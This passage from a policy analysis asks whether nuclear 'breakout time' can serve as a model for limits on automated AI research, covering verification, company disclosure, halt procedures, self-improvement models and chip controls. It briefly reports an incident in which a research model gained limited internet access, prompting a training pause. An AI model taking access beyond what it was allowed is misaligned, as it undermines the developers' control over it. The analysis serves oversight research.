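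The commentary's author argues that chips and data centers are poor evidence of a rush to automate AI research, because better algorithms or training data can matter as much and leave little physical trace. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come in spurts, so a rival could make a breakthrough before anyone knew what signs to look for. Automated research would make both problems worse, since it could produce better algorithms faster on the same chips.

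Baker and colleagues reply that frontier AI still takes thousands of specialized chips, even after advances like DeepSeek's. Harack and colleagues go further and assume that algorithms improve rapidly and that developers can spread training across many small data centers with little loss. They still think verification could work, but it would have to cover small data centers too, making it more intrusive and expensive.

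The commentary's objection is much stronger against spying than against agreed inspections, because satellites can't see a new algorithm but inspectors who can test a company's code might find it. Harack and colleagues accept that a government acting alone can't reliably learn in detail what happens in a rival's data centers. Until governments sign an agreement, they can monitor foreign companies only through spying and public information, so the commentary is mostly right for now.

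Rivals could also see danger where there is none. In one of the commentary's examples, US officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The officials might then order sabotage, and China might retaliate. Fear of attack could even push each side to strike first. Spying adds to the risk because an agent checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods.

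Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had said that governments need ways to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones. The commentary's author doubts that governments would do so accurately and quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest a more gradual response to ambiguous evidence, which seems much safer than going straight from suspicion to sabotage. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate a specific concern, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary shutdown of some computers, and finally impose partial penalties.

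The Iran nuclear deal allowed 24 days to settle access to a single site, and confirming a rush to automate AI research could easily take months if it involved more steps. Governments with a year to respond could ask questions first. With only a few weeks, they would have to choose between acting on weak evidence and risking a response that came too late.

### From an alarm to a decision

New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to The Paypers. Either deadline would use up little of even a two-month warning margin. But both apply to incidents, and a company that moved most of its research to AI systems might never have one. It could meet both deadlines without telling anyone how fast it was automating its research.

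Companies can stop their own computers much faster. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 account of its safety measures, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause came about a month after its partial two-week pause over Astra.

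The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. Stopping a job is an engineering problem that OpenAI appears to have largely solved. Stopping a research program requires people to agree that the evidence is good enough, decide which work to halt and for how long, and accept that competitors may get ahead. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can make this decision when something specific has gone wrong. But a rush to automate research might not involve an accident, and the executives who could stop it would be the ones who had ordered it.

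An outside government would have a harder time, because it would have to learn of the rush, convince itself and its allies, and then persuade or force someone else to order a halt. MIRI's draft lists the usual means of pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, and allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if these fail. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave enforcement out of their study, just as the IAEA leaves it to governments. Iran's gradual breaches after 2019 showed that prompt detection doesn't guarantee an effective response. The AI Frontiers commentary sensibly recommends settling the thresholds for action in advance.

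Governments might get some extra time after AI research is automated. Toner and colleagues note that AI systems good at AI research may still need data and practical experience before they can do much in other fields. Some workshop participants instead expected that AI able to automate AI research would quickly be good at nearly everything, so counting on this delay would be unwise.

### Making companies report

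Requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research would probably shorten detection time more cheaply than any device, at least for companies in a government's own country. Toner and colleagues, who held a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe several options for disclosure, though the participants did not settle on firm recommendations. Disclosure could be voluntary or mandatory, and companies could give sensitive details to the government and a more general account to the public. The US government could require private reports under an existing law, the Defense Production Act, or under new legislation.

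CSET's list of possible indicators includes:

- how quickly training methods are improving
- the size and difficulty of the tasks that researchers give to AI
- how often people review or correct the AI's work
- the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one
- how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, compared with those designed mainly by people

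The split in computing power looks especially useful for a breakout estimate because it would show AI systems taking over decisions about what to research. Toner and colleagues interpret it as a sign of how much managers trust the AI's judgment. A sudden change in the split would also be easier to notice than a change in the overall pace of progress, which takes months to measure.

Compulsory reporting has drawbacks. Workshop participants who had worked in government praised how willingly companies already share information informally. Under a legal requirement, company lawyers might have more say over what officials hear, and the list of required indicators could become outdated. These are good reasons to keep the rules flexible, but informal sharing depends on goodwill, and a company rushing to automate its research ahead of its rivals would have the least reason to volunteer the details.

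Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. Toner and colleagues point out that most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but an employee might be alarmed by something legal, as rapid automation of research generally is. They favor protections written for frontier AI staff and give SB 53 as an example.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also calls for companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, so that outside experts can study the trend. It recommends a return to the earlier openness about the science of AI, such as OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-3 in 2020. Publishing that much today could help competitors speed up, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for its redactions in METR's report. The confidential reports that Chan and colleagues suggest would mostly avoid this problem if governments could keep them secure.

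Self-reporting does not replace external oversight, as the United Nations brief says, and that oversight has so far been slow. METR took eleven weeks to assess one developer, Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. Regular reports in a standard form would give the next assessors existing records to start from and an earlier figure to compare with. For foreign companies that report nothing, Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence agencies.

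## Where does the comparison with nuclear breakout fail?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz finds that the comparison can help, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would not work for AI, although critics often dismiss such work because the two technologies are so different. But a time limit modeled on the Iran deal reuses a specific calculation, so any difference between the technologies that undermines that calculation is a serious problem.

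### No agreed unit

Nuclear inspectors can weigh a state's uranium and compare it with a significant quantity, but AI research has no comparable material to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that there is no commonly agreed measure of the automation of AI research, and that leading developers each report different statistics. Tadepalli's economic model of AI research includes a "technology level", but this has no natural units.

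A better benchmark would not fully solve the problem, because progress has at least two parts. Tadepalli calls them capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Models that merge the two imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. A company might have millions of AI workers that can't choose a good experiment, or an excellent AI researcher that costs too much to run in large numbers, and a single score would not distinguish the two. In nuclear breakout, a more enriched stock of uranium and more centrifuges both shorten the remaining enrichment, so analysts can calculate how much of one makes up for less of the other.

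The IAEA's significant quantity is a convention, and governments could likewise agree on a set of AI tests as their unit. But a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium is as useful for a bomb now as it was in 1945, whereas a hard test of AI can become too easy within a year, so governments would have to keep renegotiating the unit while companies approached the limit.

### No agreed end point

Nuclear breakout ends when a state has enough material for one weapon. The LessWrong essay on AI breakout time proposes two end points for AI: full recursive self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks.

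In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that progress on tasks that software can check, such as coding and mathematics, doesn't imply progress on everything else that self-improvement would require. He cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, then asked the people who had submitted the papers to grade the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

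That study shows what some agents couldn't do last summer, but other evidence is more favorable to AI. GovAI reports that in some situations AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Salvaggio's question about definition is harder to answer. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines recursive self-improvement as AI building better versions of itself "without human guidance". He also reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. This isn't recursive self-improvement by Scribner's definition, but it might be if people gave slightly less direction.

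Specialists have not settled the matter either. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which includes Jackson's work on where to draw the line, reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on what kind.

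The end point could also move. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. A company could then automate every research task people do today and still need human researchers.

A regulator could avoid much of this by choosing a dangerous capability as the end point instead of a stage of automation. Waiting for full automation might also take too long, because in Tadepalli's model progress can explode if automation spreads fast enough, even though AI never takes over every research task. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon is easier to define than full automation, and evaluators already test for it. Evaluators would still have to estimate how long a developer would take to reach that capability.

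### Is nuclear progress linear?

According to the LessWrong essay, nuclear work is linear, whereas each advance in AI speeds up the next. In its example, a state needs 50 pounds of enriched uranium for a bomb, and having the first 25 doesn't help it produce the rest any faster.

This is true of finished material, but a state can also hold a large stock of partly enriched uranium, which sharply shortens the remaining time. According to the Arms Control Association, enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach 90%. Before the interim deal of 2013, Iran had nearly enough 20% material to make a bomb after further enrichment, which is one reason its breakout time was already short. Judging by the enrichment level alone would have greatly understated Iran's progress.

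The essay is right about a deeper difference, which is that a better AI model leaves less work to do and also speeds up the rest. GovAI points out that developers can put an improved model to work on its successor almost immediately, while producing better chips usually means waiting years for factories. Partly enriched uranium also leaves less work to do, but it doesn't make the centrifuges run faster. Iran's engineers did learn to build better centrifuges, but having enriched uranium didn't help them do so.

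Analysts also know in advance how much a given stock of uranium shortens the work. Nobody knows this for AI. Tadepalli estimates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers, which in the model requires two conditions:

- **Efficiency:** λη > β
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β

As in the model GovAI uses, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A 1% rise in the technology level makes AI research η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The last term, σ, measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others.

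Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a rate of return, which has to be above 1 for the condition to hold. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress exploded in 49% of the simulations. It exploded in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion.

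A regulator therefore can't tell whether the last stage will be the fastest or the slowest. This makes a time limit hard to calculate, but the chance that the last stage will be very fast is also the essay's main argument for having one.

### A rush that looks like ordinary business

A state can enrich uranium for power stations, but enriching it to weapons grade would break with its declared civilian program. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no equivalent of this sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programs. OpenAI has announced a date for its automated researcher, and GovAI notes that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive edge. If an inspector found AI doing most of the research at a company with that stated goal, the finding would not show that the company had departed from its declared plans.

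The nuclear line was less sharp in practice, though. After 2019 Iran broke the deal's limits openly and in steps, and other governments never agreed on a response. Negotiators had also chosen where to set those limits, since a state can have civilian reasons to enrich uranium beyond 3.67%. A law or treaty could draw a similar line through commercial AI research, for example by requiring that humans choose the experiments. Hatz describes a study of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement on missiles, which concluded that future AI agreements will need technical ways to distinguish permitted systems from restricted ones.

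A common criticism of nuclear breakout time is that it measures what a state could do, not what it intends, and few states have wanted a bomb. Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states, nine, mainly to the many others that weighed the pros and cons and decided against it. This criticism is weaker for AI because the leading companies have already decided that they want automated research, so an estimate of how quickly they could achieve it is more relevant to what will happen. But companies would then cross a threshold based on that estimate in the normal course of business, even if nobody cheated.

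### Copied models and methods

One state's uranium enrichment doesn't change other states' breakout times, but a company that publishes a model's weights can shorten everyone's, and nobody can reverse this. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar point about technical knowledge, which people can copy indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce materials.

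A limit on closed models can't set a violator back further than the best open-weight model, and the gap between open and closed models may be even smaller than assumed in the LessWrong essay. GovAI cites an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four months. Competitors can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this quickly and cheaply brings them within one or two generations of the frontier.

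It replies that the most powerful models are still closed. Their owners keep the weights on their own servers, so destroying the weights would set back everyone else too, including competitors who rely on distillation. An analyst can also download the best open models and test exactly where a violator would start, which nobody could do with a secret uranium stockpile.

Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, despite its heavy security. Ord studied the project and, according to Hatz's summary, concluded that AI developers with equally good security would still leak their main ideas and have rivals close behind. But the Soviet Union still had to make its own bomb material, whereas a thief with enough chips could start using a stolen AI model almost at once.

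### Many developers with chips already

The Iran deal restricted one state that had no nuclear weapons, and five of the governments negotiating with it had them. An AI limit would have to bind the leaders in AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Each major developer would need its own breakout estimate, and the shortest would determine how much warning the world had.

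This is more manageable than it sounds, because a quick breakout takes more than a few chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, notes that most AI computing power is in large data centers. Only their owners and biggest customers are likely to be able to break out quickly.

According to the LessWrong essay, China would likely be an easier partner than Iran, whose relations with the United States have been much worse. That may be true, but the United States and China are rivals of similar strength, while several powers negotiated the Iran deal with a weaker state. Conitzer analyzes recursive self-improvement as a game in which each side decides whether to start as the other makes the same choice, whereas only Iran could break out under the nuclear deal.

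Hatz describes a discouraging precedent, the Baruch Plan. The United States proposed it to the United Nations after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one of the works she reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. China might take the same view of a limit that froze today's American lead in AI.

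### Where AI is easier to control

The strongest argument for the analogy concerns the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to uranium enrichment because each depends on a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also compares computing power with uranium, and the LessWrong essay builds on that comparison.

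The essay argues that chips are in one way easier to control than centrifuges. Most specialized centrifuge parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and a single German company, Carl Zeiss, makes their optics. Strict oversight of either company could restrict the supply of new advanced chips everywhere.

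AI Frontiers accepts that the supply chain is concentrated but thinks this is temporary. Smugglers have already taken many advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms could make the best chips less important. These are good objections to permanent controls, but they are weaker against a limit meant to preserve two or three years, because the monopoly only has to outlast the emergency. However, ASML and Zeiss can't do anything about chips already in use, which Hatz notes are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

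The monopoly may end before institutions can be built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has large gaps, and that even an advocate of similar institutions for AI expects them to take "years or decades".

### Nuclear estimates were disputed too

Defenders of the analogy can reply that nuclear breakout time was never precise either, as the Crisis Group pointed out. The Arms Control Association complains that people often discuss it without agreeing on what it means or which assumptions it uses. Breakout time still became a key measure by which members of Congress judged the Iran deal. Because they were using roughly the same measure, the deal's supporters and critics could argue about whether the 12 months it achieved was long enough.

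Expert disagreement alone is not a reason to reject AI estimates, since experts also disagreed about Iran's breakout time, but the disagreement about AI is much wider. Estimates for Iran in mid-2020 differed by about three months, whereas this year's forecasts of when AI will be able to replace human researchers differ by years. Analysts of Iran also agreed on how enrichment works, but AI experts disagree even about whether the gains from automating research will compound or stall.

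### Would another kind of threshold do better?

Regulators can use thresholds based on ability, pace or computing power without publishing a forecast. But whoever sets the limit still has to make a judgment about the future, and that judgment may not be apparent from the limit.

| Threshold | What someone has to measure | Judgment about the future | Effect of leaked models or methods |
|---|---|---|---|
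| Time remaining | Current models, chips and the speed of research | How long the rest of the journey will take | The time shrinks, so the limit has to tighten |
| Ability | Results on tests | How quickly danger could follow the permitted ability | The tests still work, but a permitted model may be closer to danger |
| Pace | Recent progress compared with an earlier period | How much progress remains before the danger | Progress speeds up, but the measurement shows it late |
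| Computing power | Chips and training runs | How much computing power a dangerous model needs | The same chips achieve more, so the limit becomes too loose |

Ability is the easiest of these to test directly, but the tests may be least informative just when regulators need them. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, with software engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warned that there might be little data on progress on those rungs until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next, which would amount to a rough estimate of the time remaining.

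A limit on the pace of AI progress could work without a defined end point. GovAI suggests that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which would slow the approach to any danger, including unforeseen ones. Such a limit would still need an agreed unit of capability.

Computing power is the closest equivalent to uranium because inspectors can count chips, but a chip can achieve more as algorithms improve. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering any cap on computing power, unless a treaty also restricted research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft would. They wouldn't know how fast to lower it, given the tenfold disagreement over algorithmic efficiency that Tadepalli found.
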